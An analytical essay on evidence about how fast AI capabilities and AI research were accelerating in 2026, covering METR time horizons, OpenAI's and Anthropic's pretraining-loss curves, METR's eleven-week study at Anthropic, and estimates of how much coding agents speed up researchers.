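To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model often fails, and by early 2026 it was running out of them. Ajeya Cotra of METR reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that the set contained only 19 software tasks estimated to take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. The 95 percent uncertainty range for its task length therefore ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which is equivalent to about 15 months of progress if task length doubles every four months.

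Results near the top of the range also depend more on details of the analysis. In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its statistical model that had inflated some recent horizons. The correction lowered those horizons by up to 20 percent but had a smaller effect on older AI models.

Timing people on longer tasks is expensive. At $150 an hour, four attempts at a 40-hour task would cost $24,000. METR relied on expert estimates of human times for 29 percent of the earlier tasks, and Faisal reports that most of the human times for the new set are estimates. The latest horizons therefore depend on these estimates as well as on measured AI performance.

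Task length may stop being a sensible unit for very long tasks. Cotra points out that nobody can usefully divide an hour of debugging among several people, but a year-long software project is mostly a collection of shorter jobs. If AI agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks and divide up the work well, they might make steady progress on projects of any length. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because dividing up a large project is itself a long task. To the extent that it did work, a modest improvement in the models could make the time horizon rise sharply, and the chart would exaggerate how much progress had sped up.

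Forecasters have also had trouble predicting the pace. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with an 80 percent chance that it would be below about 40. After seeing the result for Opus 4.6, Cotra raised the forecast to more than 100 hours. GPT-6 Astra's horizon of a working week is at the top of the first forecast's range and well below the second forecast, although stronger models have come out since.

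METR's November update also included a few tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers to use. None of the designs was good enough, according to Newsroom America, and models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models have made some progress on the design task. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while every model a year earlier had been clearly below it. But the tasks are too few and the ratings too coarse to calculate a growth rate for judgement. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, likewise found that none of six models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees.

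Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this gap makes the benchmark trend misleading. At 80 percent reliability, extrapolating from ECI scores gave the best models a horizon of 26.7 hours in September. Figures that OpenAI and Google published about work inside their own companies implied horizons of roughly 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. OpenAI's internal horizon had also grown much more slowly since June than the extrapolation predicted.

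The size of the gap depends partly on how people choose and judge the tasks. If a tenth of the tasks employees assign are impossible as described, a model must succeed at 89 percent of the others to reach 80 percent overall. Employees probably also give harder work to better models, which would hide some of the improvement. Still, Naam's comparison is a good reason not to assume that research work is becoming automatable at the pace of the benchmark trend. But four months of data from one company are not enough to establish a slower trend.

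### Whether higher spending bought the gains

Reasoning models cost more to run because of their long written working. If companies achieved the recent gains mainly by spending more on each task, progress could slow once the bills became too high. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* argues that this isn't what happened. (Inference is the running of a finished model, as opposed to its training.)

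One reader replied that it should be easy to check whether the cost of running the models on METR's tasks doubles faster than the horizon does. Suppose the horizon doubles every four months and the cost of a task at that length doubles every three months. After a year, the tasks are eight times as long and cost 16 times as much, so AI has become twice as expensive relative to a person paid by the hour.

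This comparison is useful, but the starting point also matters. If AI starts at 5 percent of the human cost, it will take more than four years at that rate to become as expensive as a person. If its cost doubles every two months instead, it will become as expensive in about 17 months. So an unsustainable trend can still last long enough to affect forecasts for the next few years.

Equal doubling times wouldn't show that spending caused the gains, either, because a task that is twice as long generally takes twice as much work, whoever does it. A more direct test would be to give old and new models the same budget for each task and compare their horizons. If the horizon still grew almost as fast, better models would account for most of the gains.

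Higher spending would also explain a single jump in scores better than a lasting change in slope. Letting a model think ten times as long can raise its score once, but repeating the gain requires another tenfold increase. The steeper slope since 2024 would therefore require budgets that keep rising or models that use them better. Companies also spent more on training, and Greenblatt had found the case for an eight-hour horizon by August 2025 reasonably compelling because they were greatly expanding reinforcement learning. GPT-5, released that month, fell far short of eight hours. Progress was faster than before, but Greenblatt saw no very large jumps.

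### What a change in 2024 can reveal about self-improvement

In the Jones equation, immediately doubling the growth rate requires at least doubling research effort, which the AI assistants of 2024 almost certainly couldn't do. A new method can evidently steepen the trend for years without that much help from AI, so a steeper trend is only weak evidence of a feedback loop. The speed-up in Anthropic's own models in late 2025 is weak evidence for the same reason.

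The change in 2024 may still have strengthened the loop indirectly. Reasoning models led to coding agents that researchers use, and researchers got more capable models sooner than they would have under the old trend. If those agents now speed up research enough to outweigh its growing difficulty, the trend should keep getting steeper. A single new method would more likely produce one speedup followed by a steady pace.

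So far, the time horizon looks more like the second case. Its doubling time barely changed during 2026, although OpenAI greatly expanded its internal use of coding models. AI's help may have been too small to matter, or it may have been just large enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding improvements. Either would produce the same straight line. Claude Fable 5.2's high ECI score is not enough to establish a new slope. The clearest public sign of a further speed-up is that the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models began to fall much faster in early 2026.

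## What the labs' pretraining loss shows

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of 13 models the company has trained since GPT-3.5. Companies usually keep such figures secret because competitors could use them to judge how far ahead the company is. The loss changed little for almost three years after GPT-4 and then fell steeply during 2026. AI's growing role in research could explain the drop, but so could a backlog of ordinary improvements that OpenAI had been slow to use.

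### What OpenAI measured

Many techniques go into a modern AI model, but Pachocki thinks they mostly make use of the intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict a very large amount of text. Predicting text is equivalent to compressing it, because a program needs fewer bits to store a text if it can predict most of what comes next. Pachocki therefore considers progress in training better predictors key to understanding progress in AI.

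OpenAI tested the base models, before any reinforcement learning, on one held-out sample of its own code. The table gives the main figures from the post, as overfeed.news reports them. The last column is $e^{-\text{loss}}$, the geometric mean of the probabilities each model assigned to the correct next tokens.

| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
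| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| A model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| The range Pachocki expects to matter next | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

The gains are small per token, but they multiply over a longer text. A fall in loss from 0.91 to 0.76 makes a typical 100-token passage more than three million times as probable.

Pachocki expects further transformative abilities from models with a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, but no theory connects a particular loss with a particular ability. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki's forecast is best understood as an extrapolation from the breakthroughs that came at about 0.76.

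Pachocki also expects pretraining methods to improve faster. AI produced a rapid series of major mathematical results in 2026, and he thinks a similar series of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027. The loss began to fall steeply before any such series of advances, so its fall needs another explanation.

### How much faster the loss is falling

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits OpenAI's figures with two straight lines that meet in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 per year before that date and by about 0.156 per year after it, 7.1 times as fast. The old pace raised the typical probability of the correct token by about 2 percent per year, and the new pace raises it by 17 percent. A fall in loss from 0.76 to 0.69 would take a little over five months at the new pace and more than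 three years at the old one.

The factor of seven is not very robust. METR puts it between four and ten, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). One reason is that the loss did not decline steadily before 2026. It fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, about as much as the fitted line falls in the three years before the break. Mowshowitz notes that it then hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. A line that started at GPT-4 instead of GPT-3.5 would be almost flat, and dividing the new pace by its near-zero slope would give a very large and meaningless ratio.

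GPT-4.5 was an exception to this plateau because it was a larger model. GPT-5.5, from 2026, had a similar loss to GPT-4.5, so part of the recent fall returned OpenAI to a level it had already reached in early 2025 with a bigger model. Only the later models, up to GPT-6.2 and a still better internal model, had losses well below that level. METR left the internal model out of its fit, so it did not affect the steep slope.

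### Possible flaws in the measurement

Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible. OpenAI concedes that its sample of code is small.

A model's loss per token depends on how its tokenizer cuts up the text. OpenAI switched to a tokenizer with a larger vocabulary between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the figures may not correct for this. For example, a file might have 1,000 tokens under the old tokenizer and 950 under the new one. A model with a loss of 0.91 per old token would then have a loss of 0.96 per new token if it predicted the whole file equally well. That difference equals more than two years of progress at the old pace. An uncorrected switch could therefore have made the 2024 plateau look flatter than it was, but it would not explain the steep fall in 2026.

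Another criticism is that newer models train on more code, which would lower their loss on OpenAI's sample even if they had become no better at predicting anything else. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) gives the amount of code in the training mix as an example of the unglamorous choices that may bring further gains.

Ivanov tested this criticism on downloadable models, using nine collections of text from the web, code and other sources. Losses on these three kinds of text were closely correlated, and the relationship between loss and capability was almost the same whichever kind was used. This makes it less likely that OpenAI's curve reflects only a shift towards code. But losses on individual collections were sometimes less closely correlated, and OpenAI used a single codebase. Also, if AI models wrote part of that code, later models trained on similar AI-written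 code would predict it unusually well.

### Why scaling laws suggest a slowdown

An acceleration is surprising because loss normally becomes harder to reduce. Researchers have found that it falls along a power law as compute grows, as Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, explains. With a floor for the part that no model could predict, the law is

$$L = L_\infty + a\,C^{-\alpha},$$

where $L$ is the loss, $L_\infty$ the floor and $C$ the effective compute. The constants $a$ and $\alpha$ depend on the text and the kind of model. If effective compute grows at a continuous rate $g$, the loss falls at the speed

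$$-\frac{dL}{dt} = \alpha\, g\,(L - L_\infty).$$

The last factor shrinks as the loss approaches the floor, so steady growth in effective compute lowers the loss by less each year. For the loss to fall seven times as fast, $g$ has to become more than seven times as large.

The following estimates assume a floor of 0.5 and an exponent of 0.15, both chosen only for illustration. At a loss of 0.9, a fall of 0.022 a year requires effective compute to grow 1.4-fold a year. At a loss of 0.8, a fall of 0.156 a year requires it to grow 32-fold. Across the industry, larger training runs and better methods have increased effective compute roughly 12- to 15-fold a year. With these constants, OpenAI's pace since February is faster than the industry's, but its pace before February was slower than the industry's by a wider margin.

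We therefore need to check whether the whole improvement since GPT-4 is unusually large. If effective compute had grown 12-fold a year for the three and a half years after GPT-4, it would have grown about 6,000-fold in total. The next table shows how much growth the law requires for a fall from 0.91 to 0.76.

| Exponent $\alpha$ | Floor $L_\infty$ | Required growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|
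| 0.15 | 0.5 | 21-fold |
| 0.15 | 0.6 | 82-fold |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 9,000-fold |
| 0.05 | 0.6 | 560,000-fold |

With the larger exponent, OpenAI has improved much less since 2023 than the industry's usual growth would predict, and the fall in 2026 could simply have come late. With the smaller exponent and the higher floor, it has improved much more. Nobody outside OpenAI knows the right values for its code. Pachocki's post lists the unknown floor as one of four difficulties, according to *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026). Raschka would like to see the same curve plotted against training compute instead of time, which would show how much of the fall came from bigger training runs.

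### Two years of improvements at once

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, gives an explanation that does not require AI to have accelerated research. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years. Around March 2026 it finished a model code-named Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. gw thinks that OpenAI solved its pretraining problems, applied the improvements that its researchers had found in the meantime, and then used chips it already had for several larger training runs in quick succession.

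The dates are consistent with this explanation. Spud appeared close to the break in the curve, and GPT-6.2 followed five to six months later. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three to four months, so there was time for another run, or for several that overlapped.

OpenAI's earlier priorities also help explain the plateau. According to SemiAnalysis' *are open models catching up*, the company built GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o to be cheaper and faster than GPT-4, not smarter. Tests of what later models know about events in particular months suggest that several, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, started from the same pretraining run. If so, their similar losses show mainly that OpenAI kept reusing one base model while it worked on reasoning.

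A rough calculation shows that a backlog could produce a break of the right size. Suppose research makes the same fall in loss possible every year, but OpenAI's models use none of the new research during the last two years before the break. In the nine months after the break, OpenAI applies the entire backlog along with the new improvements. Those nine months contain two and three-quarter years of progress, so the loss falls 3.7 times as fast as research advances. The three and a quarter years before the break contain only one and a quarter years of progress, an average of 0.38 times the pace of research. The ratio between the two rates is 9.5, near the top of METR's range, even though research never sped up.

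gw does not claim that this is definitely what happened, but calls it "the null hypothesis to beat" and criticises METR for leaving it out of its analysis. It does deserve to be the starting point, because it relies on events that OpenAI's own staff and industry analysts had described before the loss figures came out. But a backlog and AI assistance are compatible. Coding agents had become useful before Spud was finished, and they may have helped OpenAI to fix its training problems or to prepare the later runs more quickly. Brockman's remark concerns how long the work took, not how much of it AI did.

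Future models should make the two explanations easier to tell apart. In the calculation above, the underlying pace of research is 0.156 divided by 3.7, or about 0.04 a year. Once OpenAI has used up its backlog, the loss should fall at roughly that pace, so a model with a loss of 0.76 would be followed a year later by one at about 0.72. If the present pace continues, the later model would be at about 0.60. That difference is large enough that even one new model could show which pace is right.

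A continued steep fall would not prove that AI caused it, because OpenAI could be adding chips faster. The company would have to publish how much compute it used for each base model and how well its older and newer methods perform with equal compute, much as Davidson has proposed. It would also help to know when researchers discovered each important method and when OpenAI first used it in a large model. If most of the gains in the 2026 models came from methods discovered in 2024 and 2025, gw is right. If they came from methods that are only months old, and agents found many of those, AI has probably accelerated the research.

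### Anthropic's loss curve

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded to Pachocki on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's loss curve. The two companies used different texts, so their loss levels are not comparable, but each curve can still show whether loss began to fall faster. According to Techkoll, METR's updated analysis found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. METR thinks this may be partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's had been relatively flat.

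gw's explanation would lead us to expect this contrast, since a company that kept improving its base models had less of a backlog to use up. But that leaves Anthropic's own, smaller speed-up unexplained. Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year, so larger training runs are one possible cause, and help from AI models is another.

Comparing loss with ECI also shows a difference in timing between the companies. nostalgebraist found that each company's ECI trend became about twice as steep at one point, but these changes happened more than a year apart.

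| Company | ECI began rising faster | Loss began falling faster |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Mid-to-late 2024 | February 2026 |
| Anthropic | Late 2025 | 2026, less clearly |

At OpenAI, the two changes came well over a year apart, so they almost certainly had different causes. Reinforcement learning can explain the first but not the second. At Anthropic, they came within months of each other, which makes it much harder to tell whether better pretraining, more reinforcement learning or both made its models more capable.

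### What loss leaves out

Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on the ECI. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that ten times the training compute adds about 15 points. At that rate, gaining those 22 points through compute alone would have taken about 29 times as much compute.

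Loss doesn't reflect such gains because it measures how well a model predicts the next token without reasoning first. o3 can write out a long chain of reasoning, check it and try again before it answers. Pachocki acknowledges that this reasoning doesn't lower a model's loss. Kaplan reports that large-scale reinforcement learning made Anthropic's models much more capable but hardly changed their loss.

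This explains how capability could rise quickly while OpenAI's loss stayed flat, but not why capability growth did not speed up again when the loss began to fall. Neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index, the MCI, has a break in its trend in early 2026. In Ivanov's comparison of 19 downloadable models, loss and release date together accounted for 90 percent of the variation in ECI scores. About half of the yearly gain, 6.9 of 13.3 points, came without lower loss. Because the rest came with lower loss, a much steeper fall in loss should normally make ECI rise faster too.

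Three METR researchers proposed an explanation in a note on 5 December, which Techkoll describes. They suggest that models differ in how effectively they use additional output tokens, the text that a model writes while working on a task. Both indices leave the length of the output to the model. A model can therefore score higher because its base model is better or because it uses additional tokens more effectively, and the balance between these two sources of OpenAI's progress may have changed over time.

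Suppose an index rises by 16 points a year. In 2025, one point comes from better base models and 15 from better use of output tokens. In 2026, each source contributes eight. The contribution from base models has grown eightfold, but the index still follows a straight line.

The note is preliminary, and METR says its notes receive less review than its reports and don't necessarily represent the organisation's view. The explanation is plausible for the years when loss was flat. For 2026, it requires gains from the use of output tokens to have slowed, by coincidence, just enough to hide the gains from better base models. One could test the explanation by limiting old and new models to the same small number of output tokens. If it is right, scores under that limit should have begun rising faster in early 2026.

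A modest change in the indices could also have gone unnoticed, because few public models have appeared since the break. Labs may not yet have made full use of the better base models in reinforcement learning. Or these models may have improved mainly at things the benchmarks barely measure, such as the research mathematics that Pachocki mentions. In that case the loss would be a better early sign of progress than the indices. It would be a less reliable sign than the indices if the fall in loss is specific to OpenAI's code.

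### If companies begin to limit loss

Pachocki published the figures partly to propose that companies agree on limits to loss, and not cross each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit, starting with the fact that it misses much of what makes models capable. According to Lorica, Anthropic also warns that a limit would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, and that they could use the wait to find better ways to train models.

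Larsen and colleagues add that companies could manipulate the measure. In their example, a model never writes the letter Z because it gives every token containing one a probability of zero. Its loss is therefore infinite on any text with a Z, even though the model may be extremely capable. An auditor would notice this trick at once, but a company might find subtler ones. Some ordinary changes to training could also raise the measured loss without any intent to deceive.

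This matters more for interpreting OpenAI's future figures than its past ones. Before anyone proposed a limit, the company had no reason to make its models' loss look higher than it was. Once a limit is in place, a flat curve might mean that the company has run out of good ideas, has stopped using them in its models, or has found a way around the measure.

Larsen and colleagues share the concern that companies would keep discovering better algorithms while a limit stopped them from using those algorithms in more capable models. If the limit were later lifted, companies could apply all the accumulated improvements at once. Loss would then fall abruptly, as gw thinks it did in 2026, even if research had advanced at a steady pace.

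## How much AI speeds up research inside the labs

Benchmark scores and loss curves can show that a company's models are improving faster, but more chips, a new training method or a backlog of old ideas could produce the same results. Isolating AI's contribution requires investigating from inside a company, as METR did at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before and that AI was probably the main reason, but it could publish little of its evidence about the cause.

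### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The team interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. The data covered unreleased models, which METR did not try itself. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that METR could date these models by the day most employees got access to them.

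The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast, but it would not be surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

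Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that without the unreleased models, one could argue that scores jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise kept their old pace. The pseudonymous writer dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's graph and found that a jump combined with a smaller increase in slope, 1.6- to 1.7-fold instead of 1.9-fold, also fits well.

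When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up shrank to 1.4-fold. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. The 2024 speed-up may also explain the difference. Other companies' models were already improving faster during much of the earlier period, so the later increase across the industry would be smaller.

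### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80 percent. This is a share of the increase in pace, not of all progress. If the old pace is 1, the new pace is $s$ and AI causes a share $a$ of the increase, then AI multiplies the pace by

$$\frac{s}{1 + (1 - a)(s - 1)}.$$

The denominator is the pace that Anthropic would have reached without AI's help.

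| New pace relative to old | AI's effect if its share is 50% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1.2-fold | 1.3-fold | 1.4-fold |
| 1.9 | 1.3-fold | 1.6-fold | 1.9-fold |
| 2.8 | 1.5-fold | 2.1-fold | 2.8-fold |

METR's central figures imply that AI makes Anthropic's progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It also found that AI cannot yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". So far, AI has probably sped up research mainly by helping people rather than replacing them.

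Readers can't check the 80 percent figure. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. This included estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help competitors. Publishing everything might not have settled the matter, because much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure about it too.

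METR received free use of Anthropic's models for the work but no other payment from the company. One team member discussed a role with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose future access if it criticises redactions.

Anthropic's estimates were similar but slightly lower. In August, it said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the document's indicators.

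The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of the pace as a warning threshold if AI is a plausible cause. Ajeya Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the company had crossed it by mid-July.

### One speed-up at each company

nostalgebraist accepts that Anthropic sped up but doubts that AI was the cause. The industry's speed-up in 2024 was really OpenAI's, whose models then overtook the others and set the pace for everyone. Anthropic's own doubling of slope, in late 2025, is visible even in ordinary ECI scores for public models.

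Anthropic was improving slightly faster than OpenAI before either company sped up, and it has been slightly faster again since both did. This allowed it to catch up and take the lead. Each company's pace doubled only once, and its trend was roughly straight before and after, so the industry is not moving at four times its original speed.

The usual explanation for OpenAI's speed-up is large-scale reinforcement learning, not coding agents. nostalgebraist suggests that the same method, adopted a year later, could also explain Anthropic's. Adopting it late would produce the same curve as a sudden gain from AI-driven research.

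METR partly agrees with this, and thinks factors other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. Its 80 percent estimate is about the present pace, or, as Cotra (2026) summarises it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the reason capabilities are still improving so quickly. The first gains from a new method may run out after some months, and something else then has to maintain the pace.

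OpenAI's record weakens this reply. Its faster pace after 2024 lasted well over a year, and for much of that time AI assistants were far less useful than they are now. The gains from reinforcement learning evidently last longer than a few months.

METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule out nostalgebraist's explanation either. Anthropic could have moved compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning without increasing the total any faster, or could have learned to use the same compute better. However, Anthropic showed METR its compute for pretraining and reinforcement learning separately, so METR could look for a late expansion of reinforcement learning, which outsiders can't do. METR still attributed most of the current acceleration to AI. The weight this deserves depends on how much one trusts METR's judgement of evidence it can't publish.

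Anthropic's researchers do not all agree on the cause. METR quotes 11 of them, by dprkay's count. Two mentioned hiring, which one called the biggest factor and the other called one of the two biggest. A third prefers an explanation that the published report redacts, identifying it only as a factor other than AI.

Davidson points out that the speed-up is evidence for self-sustaining acceleration even if AI added little research labour. If hiring and experimental compute didn't grow faster either, then the same effort produced more progress than expected. That raises the estimated return to research, and acceleration is more likely to sustain itself when the return is higher. The evidence is weaker if the gain came from a single new method, because one method may raise the return for only a few years.

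### Bottlenecks over the next year

METR found no strong diminishing returns and no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next 12 months. Anthropic redacted the analysis of several bottlenecks, and METR isn't confident in the conclusion.

Davidson uses METR's result to test the views on compute. On the most extreme view, extra research labour barely helps unless compute grows faster too. That is hard to reconcile with the result, because the pace roughly doubled, mostly through AI, while training compute grew no faster than before. A more moderate view is that a shortage of chips would stop the speed-up at several times today's pace. Davidson finds this more plausible, but a doubling is too small to test it. The result is also weak evidence about what would happen with a fixed stock of chips, since Anthropic's training runs kept growing throughout.

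### Why measurements of uplift disagree

Published figures for AI's effect on researchers and programmers range from a slowdown to a twelvefold gain, but they measure different quantities and cover different people, models and dates.

The lowest figure comes from early 2025, when METR ran a randomised trial with experienced open-source developers working on their own projects. They took 19 percent longer when they used AI, according to the finding Willison quotes in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. The developers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster. The tools are now obsolete, so the slowdown is of historical interest, but the developers' misjudgement is a reason to distrust later self-reports.

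Repeating the trial became difficult as AI improved. METR (2026) reported in February that 30 to 50 percent of developers had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. Suppose that AI makes half of all tasks three times as fast and doesn't affect the others. If developers withhold all the tasks that AI speeds up, the trial will show no benefit, even though AI makes the full set of tasks 1.5 times as fast. METR therefore thinks its new estimate is probably a lower bound.

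Surveys can include those tasks but depend on people's judgement. In a May survey by METR (2026), the median respondent said AI had made their work three times as fast but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question. Respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, around when the trial measured a slowdown, and twice as valuable in March 2026. They expected it to be 2.5 times as valuable in March 2027.

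Speed rises more than value because AI changes what people choose to do. If a researcher uses AI to diagram a project's tasks in half an hour instead of ten hours by hand, the task is 20 times as fast. But the researcher would never have made the diagram without AI, and it may be worth less than half an hour of ordinary work. A reader of Redwood Research's blog likewise objected to measuring how much AI accelerates existing work, since a company with AI does different work.

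Anthropic's staff report larger gains. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 employees was that Mythos Preview had raised their output fourfold, according to The Decoder. Anthropic thinks the true gain is somewhat lower. Some difference from METR's survey is to be expected, because Anthropic's staff had a better model than most of the people METR surveyed. But METR (2026) found that an earlier staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and question framing. By November, Anthropic employees were informally reporting a roughly twelvefold gain from newer internal models, according to Cotra.

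The 100-fold rise in the share of OpenAI's research compute that runs coding models is a much larger number, but it measures an input, and a lab can spend far more on AI without getting much more done. The share must also have started below 1 percent, since it can't exceed 100 percent. dprkay reads from an OpenAI graph that its heaviest users, at the 90th percentile, reached about $7,500 of model use a day in mid-August, double the level five weeks earlier. If that kept doubling every five weeks, it would pass $200,000 a day within six months. Even if OpenAI's real cost is a tenth of that price, such growth can't last long.

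### From eight times the code to twice the research

Anthropic also reported that in the second quarter of 2026, its contributors merged eight times as much code into shared projects each day as in 2021–2024. The company said the figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code are a poor measure of useful work.

Speeding up one task speeds up the whole job by less. If a researcher spends half of a 40-hour week coding and AI makes coding eight times as fast, the 20 hours of coding shrink to 2.5. The other 20 hours remain, so the week's work takes 22.5 hours. The researcher is about 1.8 times as fast, and even instant coding would only double their speed.

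But Anthropic measured the amount of code, not the speed of coding. The researcher in this example also produces only 1.8 times as much code, because the code and the other work grow together. For code to rise eightfold, researchers must be using more code for each unit of other work. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that they would use more only if the extra code were useful, so how much AI helps them can be inferred from their choice.

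In the simplest version, research output is

$$Y = N^{c} O^{1-c},$$

where $N$ is the amount of code, $O$ is the amount of other work and $c$ is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If AI multiplies code by $M$ and the other work stays the same, the uplift is $U = M^{c}$. With $M = 8$ and $c = 0.5$, it is $\sqrt{8}$, or 2.83.

This formula assumes an elasticity of substitution of one between code and other work. Kwa tried other values, which hardly changed the answer.

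| Elasticity of substitution | Coding speed-up per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23-fold | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8-fold | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8-fold | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2-fold | 95% | 3.07 |

If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers soon have enough of it and spend less time coding. They could then produce eight times as much code only if AI had made coding enormously faster, which frees up a lot of time for other work. If code is a good substitute, they spend almost all their time coding, and a much smaller speed-up is enough to produce that much code.

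The two effects nearly cancel because of a numerical coincidence. When half of the time went to coding, a small change in the elasticity $\sigma$ away from one changes the uplift by

$$\Delta \ln U \approx \tfrac{1}{4}\left[\tfrac{1}{2}(\ln M)^2 - \ln M\right](\sigma - 1).$$

The bracket is zero when $\ln M = 2$, so when $M = e^2 \approx 7.4$, which is close to eight.

The result depends much more on the quality of the code. AI probably speeds up routine code more than code where mistakes have serious consequences. Allowing for this lowers Kwa's estimate of the uplift to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI also tends to write longer programs. In METR's 2025 trial, a subgroup of developers wrote about 1.8 times as many lines per task when they could use AI, though this figure is very uncertain. Dividing by 1.8 reduces the increase in code from eightfold to 4.4-fold, and the uplift to between 1.8 and 2.1.

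Wordier code probably doesn't explain most of the recent growth in Anthropic's code per person. That figure was 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, when AI already wrote most of the code, and it rose to 5.8 times and then 8 times in the next two quarters. Kwa doubts that AI's code became that much wordier in half a year.

The weakest assumption is that researchers divide their time in the way that best advances research. They may write more code because it has become easy or enjoyable. If new code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be and half of it is worthless, the eightfold increase shrinks to 2.7-fold, and the uplift falls to 1.6. But the calculation also assumes that AI helps only with code. If AI makes the other work 1.3 times as productive, the basic estimate rises from 2.8 to 3.2. Other METR researchers disagree with Kwa's conclusion. Kwa's own best guess is about 2.5, which is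 reasonable for coding agents in mid-2026 but could easily be too high by half.

### From faster researchers to faster progress

If a company's researchers work 2.5 times as fast, its progress speeds up by less than that, because experiments also need computing power and AI doesn't provide more of it. Kwa quotes a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt that the speed of research is the speed of labour to the power of 0.55 multiplied by compute to the power of 0.45. By this rule, if compute stays the same, that speedup in labour makes research 1.7 times as fast.

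Progress also comes from training larger models, not just from better methods. Suppose half of past progress came from better methods and half from more training compute, and compute keeps growing at its old rate. If research becomes 1.7 times as fast, overall progress becomes about $0.5 + 0.5 \times 1.7 = 1.35$ times as fast.

The table applies both steps to the reported figures, treating each as an uplift to all of a researcher's work.

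| Source of the figure | Researcher uplift | Speed of research | Overall pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's May survey, low | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| METR's May survey, high | 2 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Kwa's best guess | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Anthropic's staff, March | 4 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| Anthropic's staff, November | 12 | 3.9 | 2.5 |

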